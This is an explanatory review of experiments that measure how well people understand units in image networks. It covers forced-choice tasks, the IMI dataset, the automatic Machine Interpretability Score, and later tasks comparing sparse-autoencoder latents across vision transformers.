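The researchers therefore adjusted the settings for each unit. They ran gradient ascent for at least 2,500 steps and stopped when the gradient indicated that little progress remained. They raised the weight of the diversity term tenfold at a time until the images activated the unit less strongly than the best photographs did. They then used binary search to find the largest weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as those photographs. They made no synthetic images for the two ViT networks, because the only published method for ViTs adds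 so much noise that it amounts to a random search.

Participants scored higher with natural references than with synthetic ones for all seven remaining networks, including the robust ResNet-50, whose training against adversarial examples should have made its synthetic images cleaner. Those images did help participants significantly more than the ordinary ResNet-50's, and more than those of every other network except GoogLeNet, but photographs still helped far more.

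Participants shown synthetic images also seem to have had little idea when they were right. Their more confident answers were more often correct for two networks at most, compared with almost every network when the reference images were natural.

The units that people understood well from photographs were often different from those they understood well from synthetic images. Scores for the two kinds of explanation were moderately correlated in a few networks, but there was no general pattern. A score therefore measures how well people understand a unit from one kind of explanation, and a low score does not show that the unit is uninterpretable.

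### Less extreme queries

The researchers had made the task as easy as they could, so a score of 80% may overstate how well people understand these units. For each unit, the strongly activating references came from the 180 photographs in ImageNet's training set that activate it most, and the strong queries were the next 20. The training set has over a million photographs, so every strong query was within the top 0.02%. The weak queries were chosen the same way, from the photographs that activate the unit least.

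For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, the researchers repeated the experiment with the strong query drawn from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations ("medium"), the 95th ("hard") or the 85th ("very hard"). They also made the weak query correspondingly less extreme. The references stayed at the extremes, so participants had the same explanation but had to apply it to more ordinary photographs.

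The paper describes a drastic drop in accuracy with natural references at the medium level, and accuracy fell further at the harder levels. The paper plots these scores but does not give the numbers. With synthetic references, accuracy was already close to chance at the medium level. The researchers did not test synthetic references at the harder levels because people had struggled with them even on the easy task.

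By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units in this part of the study were the same at every level, so the change of units could have caused part of the drop. The researchers repeated the analysis with just those 63 and again found a rapid decline.

They describe the medium task as only slightly harder, and in percentiles the step is small, from above 99.98 to 99. But in the easy task, fewer than 200 photographs ranked above the strong query, while more than ten thousand activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile does. This difference makes it less surprising that people did worse. The result is no less damaging for the explanations, because even the medium query activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the photographs in the dataset.

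Scores fell for almost every unit, but by very different amounts. A unit's score on the easy task did not strongly predict the size of its drop, so people could seem to understand a unit well at its most extreme activations but understand it poorly at slightly less extreme ones.

Some of this reshuffling must be noise. If people score 80% on a unit in the easy task and 60% in a harder one, with 30 independent answers each time, the 20-point difference has a standard error of about 12 points. Some of the highest scores in the easy task were also high partly by chance, and these would tend to drop even if the researchers had repeated the same task. This noise doesn't explain why the average fell, but it makes it hard to tell how the harder task affected any single unit.

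### What a high score at the extremes leaves open

Suppose the 200 photographs that most strongly activate a unit all show red buses. One participant concludes that the unit responds to red buses, and another that it responds to anything red. In the easy task, the strong query is another red bus, and both participants choose it. At the 95th percentile, the strong query might be a bowl of tomatoes and the weak one a snowy field. The second participant still gets the right answer, while the first has to guess. Both explanations get a perfect score on the easy task because it never includes a photograph that fits one explanation but not the other.

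Before this experiment, Borowski and colleagues had mentioned a related concern about feature visualization, that images optimized for maximum activation may not reveal features that produce, say, 70% of that maximum. The same concern applies to photographs that produce the highest activations.

Real units can mislead in this way. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes a unit that seemed to detect monarch butterflies, because they dominated the photographs that activated it most. But photographs of monarchs occurred at every level of activation, and 72 of them (5.8%) gave an activation of zero. Someone who thinks of this unit as a monarch detector would do very well with extreme queries, but would choose wrongly whenever a monarch with zero activation appeared beside a photograph of something else that activated the unit moderately.

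Ordinary photographs matter because the rest of the network receives a unit's activation whether it is large or small. If an explanation works only for the top 0.02% of photographs, we can't reliably use it to infer what the unit contributes for the others.

### Whether the harder task is fair

Some decline was inevitable because the two queries were now closer together in activation. Zimmermann and colleagues had seen the same tendency with partly covered photographs in 2021. The 2023 experiment also showed that the decline begins almost as soon as the queries' activations are no longer extreme.

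Boredom and fatigue can't be the whole explanation either, because a simple computer rule was also less accurate when the queries were less extreme. Klindt and colleagues tested this rule, which picks whichever query most resembles one of the nine strong references, on a version of the task. Evidently, for both software and people, a photograph's resemblance to the most extreme examples is a poorer guide to its activation in the middle of the range.

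Zimmermann and colleagues discuss a more serious objection, that participants given medium or hard queries might have to predict one kind of behaviour from examples of another. This could happen if the distribution of a unit's activations had two separate humps, a large one for most photographs and a small one at the top for, say, faces. The references would all come from the small hump and the medium or hard queries from the large one, where the unit might be responding to something else. The researchers reply that the activations form a single hump that tapers off smoothly, so they expect the harder queries to involve much the same behaviour as the easy ones.

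This reply has two weaknesses. First, the distributions in the paper come from 15 units of GoogLeNet, but the harder tasks used ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. Second, a distribution with a single peak can still contain two kinds of behaviour. For example, two equally common bell curves of the same width merge into one peak if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. A polysemantic unit that responds about equally to cars and cats may therefore show only one peak.

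Even if the objection were right, the explanations would still cover only part of what the unit does. The most extreme photographs would illustrate a special kind of behaviour, and people who saw only those photographs would learn little about the unit's response to most inputs. The task would be unfair to the participants, who could not be expected to succeed, but it would still correctly show this limitation of the explanations.

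Another problem is that percentiles don't fix how much the two queries differ in activation. If a unit responds to a feature found in one photograph in 500, a photograph at the 99th percentile already lacks that feature, so participants have to compare two photographs without it. If another unit responds to a common colour, a photograph at the 85th percentile may still contain plenty of it. The "medium" task could therefore be nearly impossible for the first unit and easy for the second. This may be one reason the drop varied so much between units, and it means the average drop partly reflects how rare the units' features are.

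### The dataset and the cost of asking people

The researchers published their results as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (IMI, 2023). It was the first to contain psychophysical measurements of interpretability for several networks and several kinds of explanation. It includes the query images, the explanations, and the participant's choice, confidence rating and reaction time for each response. The first version, from July 2023, had over 120,000 responses. According to the final paper, there are more than 130,000, covering 767 units across all the experiments. Responses that failed the checks are in a separate file, which the researchers recommend using with care.

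They intended the dataset for building automatic measures that estimate how well people would understand a unit. They also tested two simple predictors themselves, on the idea that a unit would be easier to understand if it responded to one spot in the image instead of the whole scene, or if it responded to few images. Neither property reliably predicted people's scores.

The main argument for automation is cost. Each participant received $2.79, for a target wage of $15 an hour, and the whole study cost around $12,000, including platform fees and payment for people whose answers failed the checks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel fit an automatic score to IMI and estimate that using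 people to test the more than 70 million units in 835 networks would cost over a billion dollars. At the rate estimated for GoogLeNet, it would cost nearer $250 million, still far beyond a typical research budget.

An automatic measure that is quick to compute would also let developers train networks to be more interpretable, since they could calculate it repeatedly during training. The results would depend on the human data used to fit the measure. Seven of the nine networks in IMI have human scores only for the most extreme queries. A measure fitted to those scores would reward units that people can match at the extremes, whether or not people understand how the units respond to ordinary photographs.

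## 2023 to 2026: replacing participants with an automatic score fitted to their answers

An automatic measure of interpretability is only useful if it agrees with results from people, and an early comparison gave reason to doubt that it does. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) tested three methods that rank the pixels of a photograph by how much they contributed to a network's decision about whether a face was angry or happy. Each of the 62 participants saw only the top-ranked pixels, at first 5% of the image and eventually 60%, and had to name the emotion. They were most accurate with guided backpropagation and least accurate with the simplest method, which ranks pixels by their gradient.

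Biessmann and Refiano then gave the same masked faces to the network and compared the methods by the network's accuracy, as researchers often do to avoid the expense of testing people. This time no method was clearly best, and the gradient sometimes ranked first. They concluded that measures computed without people do not represent how useful an explanation is to people.

The network may have been part of the problem. It classified about 59% of the 114 available faces correctly, which is worse than the 61% it would have scored by always answering "happy". Such a weak classifier can hardly distinguish between three ways of masking a face. The experiment therefore doesn't show that automatic measures fail in general, but it is a good reason to check each one against human answers. The IMI dataset made such checks possible for units of image networks, and researchers used it to test a different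 substitute for participants, a measure of how similar two images look to people.

### An index of how alike the top images look

Klindt and colleagues started from the idea that a unit is easy to understand if the images that activate it most strongly look alike. They took the five images in a dataset with the highest activations, x₁ to x₅, and calculated an interpretability index:

II(u) = (1/M) · Σⱼ Σₖ sim(xⱼ, xₖ), with M = 5

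Here sim is any measure of how similar two images are. (A true average over all 25 combinations would divide by M², but that would only scale every unit's index by the same factor.) Suppose two photographs of the same kind of thing have a similarity of 0.7, and two of different things have 0.2. If a unit's top five images all show cars, the average similarity between different photographs is 0.7. If three show cars and two show cats, it falls to 0.4. The index is therefore lower for polysemantic units, at least when their top images include more than one of the things they respond to.

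Klindt and colleagues tried three versions of sim. One compares average colours and another checks whether two images have the same category label. The third, LPIPS, runs both images through an image network and compares the responses at several layers, using learned weights.

The researchers could not compare the index directly with people's answers in IMI, because people chose between two queries and the index does not produce choices. They instead built a simulated participant that follows their rule, picking the query most similar to a strong reference as measured by LPIPS, and tested how well its choices agreed with people's. They measured agreement by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The highest AUC was 0.71, and agreement was good only for the early layers of ResNet-50.

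For this reason, they restricted the rest of their work on artificial networks to the first of ResNet-50's four main groups of layers, in a version trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories. Their finding that clustering produces more interpretable directions than a sparse autoencoder therefore depends on an index they had checked only indirectly and in a differently trained network. The human answers were also about single units, so they provide no direct evidence about directions that combine several units.

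They didn't use the simulated participant's accuracy as the index because it was often at or near 100%, and when two units both score 100%, accuracy doesn't show which is easier to understand.

### From similarity to a probability

Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by calculating the probability of choosing correctly instead of recording each choice as right or wrong. They call the result the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS).

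The trials are the same as in the human experiment, with nine strongly activating references E₊, nine weakly activating ones E₋, and two queries, q₊ and q₋. DreamSim, a similarity measure, turns each photograph into a list of numbers by running it through several vision networks. The similarity f of two photographs is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. DreamSim's developers had adjusted these networks to match people's judgments of which images look alike, so the score still depends on human judgments, although calculating it requires no participants.

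A query's similarity to a set of references is its average similarity to the nine photographs:

s(q, E) = mean of f(q, e) over all e in E

The next step compares, for each query, its similarity to the strong references with its similarity to the weak ones:

Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)

The subtraction matters because some photographs, such as cluttered street scenes, may resemble almost everything a little. This raises both terms and cancels out. The simulated participant favours the correct query if Δ₊ is larger than Δ₋, and the margin between them determines the probability:

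p = σ((Δ₊ − Δ₋) / α)

The sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape and equals 0.5 at t = 0, so a trial with no margin counts as a guess. The constant α = 0.16 acts much like the noise in signal detection theory, because a larger α keeps p closer to 0.5 for the same margin.

Suppose DreamSim gives these average similarities in one trial:

| | To the strong references | To the weak references | Difference |
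|---|---|---|---|
| Strong query | 0.55 | 0.25 | Δ₊ = 0.30 |
| Weak query | 0.28 | 0.48 | Δ₋ = −0.20 |

The margin is 0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50. Dividing by 0.16 gives 3.125, so p = σ(3.125) ≈ 0.96. The MIS is the average of p over 20 trials with different photographs. If ten trials resembled this one and the other ten had a margin of zero, the unit would score 0.73.

The published formula multiplies the margin by α instead of dividing by it, and so does the formula in the earlier workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). The researchers can't have obtained their results this way. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so each Δ lies between −2 and 2 and the margin is at most 4. With α = 0.16, the highest possible score would be σ(0.64) ≈ 0.65, but the paper reports average scores of 0.99 for some groups of units. With division, a margin of 0.74 is enough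 to reach 0.99. Anyone who programs the score from the printed formula would find almost every unit close to chance. The trial in the table, for example, would get 0.52.

Zimmermann and colleagues chose α so that the MIS covers roughly the same range as the human scores, using a random 5% of the units in IMI (about 40 units). Because they adjusted only one number, overfitting to the dataset was unlikely.

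### How well any score could predict people

Human scores are uncertain. If people's true success rate on a unit is 80% and the experimenter collects 30 answers, the observed percentage has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073, or about 7 points. Two equally easy units could score 73% and 87% by chance, and no automatic score could predict which would be higher.

This noise limits the correlation that even a perfect predictor can reach. Suppose the true success rates vary between units with a standard deviation of 10 points, or a variance of 100. The noise adds a variance of about 53, so the observed scores have a variance of about 153. The correlation between true and observed scores is then √(100/153), or 0.81. This limit, called the noise ceiling, rises with the number of answers per unit. With 120 answers, it would be 0.94 in this example.

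Zimmermann and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 0.82 for IMI by running a simulation 1,000 times. They modeled each answer as a biased coin toss, with the unit's observed score as the chance of success. This figure is approximate, partly because a unit's 30 answers aren't fully independent. Three people answered each of ten trials, so if some trials are harder for everyone, the unit's score also depends on which trials it got.

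### The check against human answers

Across the units in IMI, the MIS correlates with the human scores at 0.80, just below the estimated ceiling. The researchers also tried LPIPS and a third similarity measure, DISTS, in place of DreamSim:

| Similarity measure | Correlation across network averages | Correlation across single units |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | about 0.5 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
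| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The per-unit correlation is better evidence for the MIS than the close match between network averages, which Zimmermann and colleagues call "strong evidence for the validity of the metric". LPIPS also reaches 0.98 on the averages, although it predicts single units much less well. Averaging over many units removes most of the noise but can hide large errors about individual ones. The comparison also has 14 points instead of nine, because people had done the task in several settings for two of the networks. Some of these settings had harder, less extreme queries, so part of the correlation may only show that people's performance and the MIS both drop on such queries.

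A correlation close to the ceiling also doesn't prove that the score is nearly perfect, because 30 answers per unit are too few to reveal most of the remaining errors. The researchers acknowledge that they might need more human answers to tell whether a future version is better.

They then tested whether the MIS could predict how well people would do on new units. They calculated the score for every unit in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that people had not seen in the earlier experiments, and picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each network. The highest scores averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. On Mechanical Turk, 236 new participants did the usual forced-choice task. They did significantly better on the high-scoring units than on randomly chosen units, and significantly worse on the low-scoring ones.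 Their accuracy was also close to the predicted values.

The correlation in the new data was 0.85. This is higher than before, but it doesn't mean the score had become more accurate, because selecting units from both ends of the range makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The paper describes the test as a causal intervention, although the researchers only chose which units to show and changed nothing in the networks. The test is still the strongest evidence that the MIS can stand in for participants on this task, because the result was predicted in advance. The low-scoring group shows that GoogLeNet, which many researchers consider unusually easy to interpret, contains units that people hardly understand from their exemplars.

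### What the score showed on 835 networks

Calculating the MIS takes little more than one pass of a large image dataset through each network. The program can store DreamSim's list of numbers for every photograph and reuse it for all units. Scoring one network took less than an hour on average on a single graphics processor. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks, leaving out each network's first and last layers and any units whose activation never changes.

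The networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly all networks, and the averages differed mainly because some networks had many more poor units. In the networks whose units varied most, the distribution of scores had two peaks, the lower one just above 0.5. Units around the lower peak are nearly impossible to understand from their exemplars, at least according to the MIS.

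Networks that classify ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores. The correlation is −0.54 in the paper's plot and −0.5 in its text, so differences in accuracy would account for 25% to 29% of the variance in the average scores. The 2023 human experiment found no relationship, but it tested only nine networks. With nine, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.67 to be statistically significant, so the two results don't conflict. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, later tested people on six networks and also found no correlation with performance, though six are again too few to rule out a moderate one.

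The 835 networks differ in design and training data as well as in accuracy, so any of these differences could be responsible. Comparing one network at different stages of training avoids this problem. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet and calculated the MIS after each one. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined over the rest of training while accuracy kept rising. The researchers suggest that the network first learns detectors for simple features, such as the colour blue, which makes it slightly more likely that a photograph shows a fish. People easily recognise such features. They think later training replaces these detectors with more complex ones.

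The average score was well above 0.5 even before training. The units of an untrained network have random weights, and many of them depend heavily on colour, so the photographs that activate them most and least may look quite different. People might well predict such units correctly. But the result shows that a high score doesn't mean that a unit has learned anything, or that the network uses it for an identifiable purpose.

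Scores also varied within networks, starting high in the early layers, falling over the first fifth of the network, rising until the last tenth, and then falling again. Layers with more units tended to score higher, which is consistent with the superposition hypothesis. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between width and score was 0.94, but it was calculated from the averages of only five groups of layers. The researchers also note that width may be correlated with other differences between layers, such as depth.

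In a smaller analysis, they used the score to compare sparse autoencoders with the layers they were trained on. In a GoogLeNet layer whose channels averaged 0.91, the latents scored about the same. In a ResNet-50 layer with an average of 0.85, the latents of a sparse autoencoder with ten times as many units reached 0.92. In that layer, scores rose as the number of simultaneously active latents fell from 233 to about 100, and changed little below that. Sparse autoencoders therefore helped only in the layer whose original units were harder to understand, but two layers are too few to establish a rule. Adding latents may not always help, since Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that larger sparse autoencoders can match human-labelled concepts less well when one attribute of an image changes.

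### What the score inherits from the human task

The MIS is meant to predict how people do on the forced-choice task, so it is only as informative as the task. Rearranging the margin shows one consequence:

Δ₊ − Δ₋ = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₋, E₊)] + [s(q₋, E₋) − s(q₊, E₋)]

The first bracket measures how much better the strong query matches the strong references, and the second measures how much better the weak query matches the weak references. In the worked example, they contribute 0.27 and 0.23, so almost half of the margin comes from photographs that show what the unit does not respond to. A unit could score 0.96 with a first bracket of zero if all its weak references were snowy fields and the weak query was another snowy field. The simulated participant would then succeed by exclusion, as some participants in 2020 said they had. Colin and colleagues found that people still beat chance when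 the strong references were almost uninformative, so close agreement between the score and human accuracy doesn't prove that either depends on identifying what activates a unit.

The score is also limited, like the task, to the most extreme photographs. It can be calculated with less extreme queries, and Zimmermann and colleagues did so at the 2nd and 98th percentiles. But IMI has human answers to less extreme queries for only two networks, so there is much less evidence that this version would match people's answers for other networks.

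Like the human scores, the MIS depends on the kind of explanation. When feature visualizations replaced photographs and α stayed the same, the MIS still correlated with human scores at 0.95 across networks. The researchers did not report the correlation across single units for these images, which would have been the more demanding check. They suggest combining the scores for several kinds of explanation to get a general score for a unit.

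These limits matter more if developers train networks to score well. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that such networks might get excellent scores while their inner workings remain hard to understand, and that people might then trust the networks too much.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also proposes automatic measures and compares them with people's judgments in user studies. It has separate measures for properties such as the clarity and polysemanticity of a unit's examples.

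### Odd-one-out tasks and the step to text

The scores above apply to images, and all of them need a measure of similarity that agrees with people's judgments. Zimmermann and colleagues left open whether their approach could work for language models and called this "an exciting direction". *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* adapts existing tests to score latents without first writing descriptions of them, and compares the results with human evaluations.

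In *AutoPsych*, a conference poster from May 2026, Issa, Liu and Klindt propose a framework for measuring how consistent a unit's top inputs are, much as the interpretability index did in 2023. They say it is readily adaptable to text and biological data as well as images. The framework again replaces participants with similarity models such as DreamSim, but the task is to find the odd one out among several items instead of choosing between two queries. If a unit's top inputs have something obvious in common, an item from elsewhere should stand out.

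A second task, called cross-odd-one-out, is meant to roughly indicate how many distinct concepts a set of units covers. An average score over single units can't show this. If a sparse autoencoder had 5,000 latents that all detected blue skies, each would be easy to understand and the average would be excellent, but together they would reveal very little about the network.

For text, this approach would need a similarity model that matches how people compare passages. The choice of model matters a lot, since replacing LPIPS with DreamSim in the vision experiments raised the correlation across units from about 0.5 to 0.8. The poster's abstract names no similarity model for text and reports no results for language models. Issa and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method needs no written descriptions, because it can also score units that are hard to put into words. But this means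 the method can't test whether a written description is true.

For example, the top texts for the exclamation-mark unit all express thanks. A similarity model that compares meanings would therefore give the unit a high consistency score, which would seem to confirm the false description of it as a gratitude detector.

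## 2024 to 2026: what the forced-choice task had really measured

Some participants in the 2020 laboratory study said they had recognised the weak query and chosen the other one, but nobody measured how well people could do with this shortcut until 2026. The researchers who did, mostly at Brown University and the ELLIS Alicante institute, had started by questioning whether the earlier experiments were right to test single neurons.

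### Neurons against directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, compared neurons with directions that combine many neurons. They started from 80 neurons in ResNet-50, nearly all of them from the 2023 experiment, and looked for one direction to set against each. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activate it most and recorded how its whole layer responded to them. This gives a table A, with a row for each photograph and a column for each neuron in the layer. They then approximated the table as

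A ≈ Z·Dᵀ

where D holds ten directions, Z holds the amount of each direction in each photograph, and no entry may be negative. This is non-negative matrix factorization. Because the directions can only add up and never cancel out, most of the amounts tend to be zero or close to it. If a neuron responds to both cars and cats, the hope is that one direction will pick up the cars and another the cats. Colin and colleagues kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs.

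Of the 560 people recruited for three experiments, 393 passed the checks and were included in the analysis. Each person did the usual forced-choice task with either neurons or directions. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| References | Participants analysed | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak photographs | 138 | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| Weak photographs matched to the strong ones by subject | 133 | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
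| Matched, with four photographs on each side replaced by synthetic images | 122 | 74.1 ± 1.7% | 80.0 ± 1.6% |

Directions did significantly better in all three experiments, though only barely in the first (p = 0.04). Their advantage was largest in the last group of layers, at 8, 17 and 19 points respectively.

The first result also depended on how the researchers picked the direction. When they instead picked the one that was most often the strongest across a wider set of 2,900 photographs, the advantage was not significant (p = 0.16). The later experiments used only the rule that had worked better, so they can't show how much the choice of rule matters.

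The second experiment was an early attempt to block the shortcut. In one trial of the first experiment, the weak references included monkeys, and it was easier to conclude that the neuron did not detect monkeys than to say what it did detect. The researchers therefore looked for weak references with the same ImageNet labels as the strong ones. When they found too few, they used broader categories. Many of the matches were loose, and the researchers considered the control only partly successful.

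*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper, replaces the third experiment with one on a second network, VGG16. Colin and colleagues found a difference between the two networks when the units were directions (85.1% against 81.5%), but found no difference when the units were neurons.

Suppose one network has features that people easily recognise but packs three of them into each neuron, while another has more obscure features but only one per neuron. People might score 77% on the neurons of both. Testing directions instead of neurons would separate the features in the first network and show that they are clearer. The nine networks could differ in this way despite their nearly equal scores in 2023.

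### Taking away the informative photographs

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured the shortcut directly. They took trials for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 from the 2023 experiment and replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000, which reveal little or nothing about what the unit responds to. They kept the weakly activating references, so participants could still rule out a query that resembled them.

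Participants who could use only the strong references should have been right half the time. They did better than that with both networks:

| Network | Participants | Trials | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% |

In 2020, people who saw no references scored close to chance. That experiment used a different network, but it suggests that the extra points here came from the weak references, not from the queries themselves.

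So the two networks have different chance levels, 6.4 points apart, and their published scores differed by only three. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's own baseline from its score in 2023:

ResNet-50: 83 − 60.0 = 23.0

ViT-B/32: 80 − 53.6 = 26.4

(They print the second result as 27.) ResNet-50 was ahead before the subtraction and is behind after it.

It is well established that the baselines differ, but the new ranking is uncertain because all four numbers in the subtraction are estimates. Colin and colleagues read a margin of about two points off the 2023 plot for ResNet-50. If each published score has that margin, the corrected difference is 3.4 points with a margin of about 4.

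Subtracting the baseline is also only one way to correct for it. Another is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible, which is 40 points from a baseline of 60% and 46.4 points from 53.6%. This gives 23/40, or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4, or 56.9%, for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. The control experiment shows that a three-point difference in raw accuracy is weak evidence of which network is easier to understand, but it doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is easier.

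We also can't tell from the baseline exactly how many answers in the original task came from elimination. People who have informative references may not need it. On the other hand, participants were told to match the references on the right, which in the control experiment were useless and possibly distracting. Someone who ignored them and used only the weak references might have scored higher than 60%.

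### What happens to the earlier results

Participants clearly learned something from the strong references, since their accuracy was 23 to 26 points higher with them than without. In 2020, photographs were still more helpful than synthetic images when participants saw a single strongly activating image and had no weak reference to help them rule out a query. But adding weak references helped more when the references were photographs, so ruling out queries this way may have widened the gap in the main comparison. The 2021 task with partly covered photographs had no weak references, so this shortcut did not affect it, although others did.

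The comparison of nine networks is weakened most, because the only two baselines anyone has measured are more than six points apart. The other seven could differ by as much or more, so larger networks could be easier or harder to interpret even though the scores look equal. The finding that larger networks are no easier to interpret may still be right, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it seemed to.

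Accuracy fell within the same network when the queries were less extreme, so different baselines between networks can't explain the drop. Part of it could still come from participants losing the elimination shortcut, because a weak query from nearer the middle of the range looks less like the weak references and is harder to rule out. Nobody has repeated the control experiment with such queries.

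### Clicking where a latent responds

Colin and colleagues proposed two tasks that show only one query or none, so participants cannot answer by eliminating a wrong alternative. The units were latents of sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text.

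The researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and tested the three latents that mattered most to each network's classification of it. This made 1,677 trials per network and covered about 5,900 different latents in total. They didn't choose latents at random because that might have compared an important part of one network with a trivial part of another.

The first task measures localizability. Participants saw a synthetic image for the latent, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and a heatmap of each photograph showing where the latent responds. They then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the latent to respond. The heatmaps came from RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes.

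The score depends on how hot the clicked pixel is compared with the rest of the new photograph's heatmap. Let p be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and pμ the share that are no hotter than the heatmap's average. The published formula simplifies to

s = 0.5 · p / pμ, if p is below pμ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − pμ) / (1 − pμ), otherwise

A click on the hottest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5. Suppose the latent responds to one small spot, so that 80% of the pixels are cooler than average. A click on a pixel hotter than 95% of the picture (p = 0.95) scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.20 = 0.875. A click on a pixel hotter than 60% of the picture (p = 0.60) scores only 0.5 × 0.60/0.80 = 0.375.

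Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks on this heatmap would average 0.35. Four-fifths of them would land on pixels cooler than average, where the mean score is 0.25, and one-fifth on hotter pixels, where the mean is 0.75 (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35). Random clicks average 0.5 only when half of the pixels are cooler than average. Chance is therefore lower for latents that respond to small spots. The lower chance level can't explain the study's main result, because the networks with the most concentrated responses still scored highest.

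A bigger worry is that people tend to look at the main object in a photograph and click there, and latents that matter for classifying the photograph presumably often respond to that object. A participant who ignored the explanation and always clicked on the main object might do quite well, much as a main-object rule did in the 2021 experiment. Colin and colleagues argue that participants must rely on understanding because there is no distractor to exploit. Checking this would require a group that clicked without seeing any explanation, which they did not test, although they had used this kind of control to expose the problem with the forced-choice task.

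### Describing a latent in words

The second task measured what the researchers call semanticity. Participants saw the same kind of explanation, wrote a one-sentence description of what the latent responds to, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For this task, they chose about 300 latents per network, spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest to localize.

The researchers used CLIP to score how well each description fit the images. CLIP learned to match images with captions, so it can convert both into lists of numbers and compare them. The researchers cropped a small square around the point of strongest activation in each of the nine most strongly activating photographs, then averaged the cosine similarity between the description and the nine squares. They call this score "plausibility", although it doesn't involve people judging how convincing a description is. Scores ranged from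 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images for a different latent averaged 0.19.

They also measured how closely people's descriptions of the same latent agreed. A sentence-comparison model called MPNet converted each description into a list of numbers, and the score is the average similarity between pairs. If one person writes "dog ears" and another "pointed shapes", agreement is low, which suggests that the latent is ambiguous.

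This is useful for studying language models because it shows that researchers can score free descriptions without asking anyone whether they sound right. But a false description can do well on both scores. If most readers took the exclamation-mark unit for a gratitude detector, their descriptions would fit all the exemplars and agree with each other. The image version has the same weakness, because it scores each description on photographs that the participant saw before writing it.

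Colin and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP can't establish whether a description captures what the latent does. They say a direct test is not currently possible because these networks provide no reliable way to check whether a sentence matches one of their features. But a researcher could test the description without putting the sentence through the network, by collecting new photographs that fit it and others that don't, then recording how strongly the latent responds to each. With a language model, the researcher could write the new inputs instead of collecting them.

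### Six networks compared

About 440 people took part through Prolific, a recruitment website, and 377 passed the checks, which included answering all four catch trials correctly. The researchers analysed about 13,400 of their responses. Colin, Oliver and Serre report in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* that 228 people did the clicking task, about 40 per network.

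That leaves only one or two clicks for most latents. The researchers accepted this because a pilot with 80 units had suggested that testing more units makes a network's average more reliable than testing the same units repeatedly. The results are therefore useful for comparing networks but provide little information about any single latent. The table gives each network's median scores and average confidence.

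| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability (%) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Fit to the images | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised networks of the same size. The supervised ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, fit and agreement, but the smaller supervised network, ViT-S, was only about level with DINOv3 and CLIP on localizability.

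The experiment may also have favored ViT-B, because the photographs, the sparse autoencoders and the measure of each latent's importance all relied on ImageNet, and supervised networks of this kind are normally trained to classify ImageNet's categories. A foundation model may have clear features for things that ImageNet hardly covers, and this experiment would miss them.

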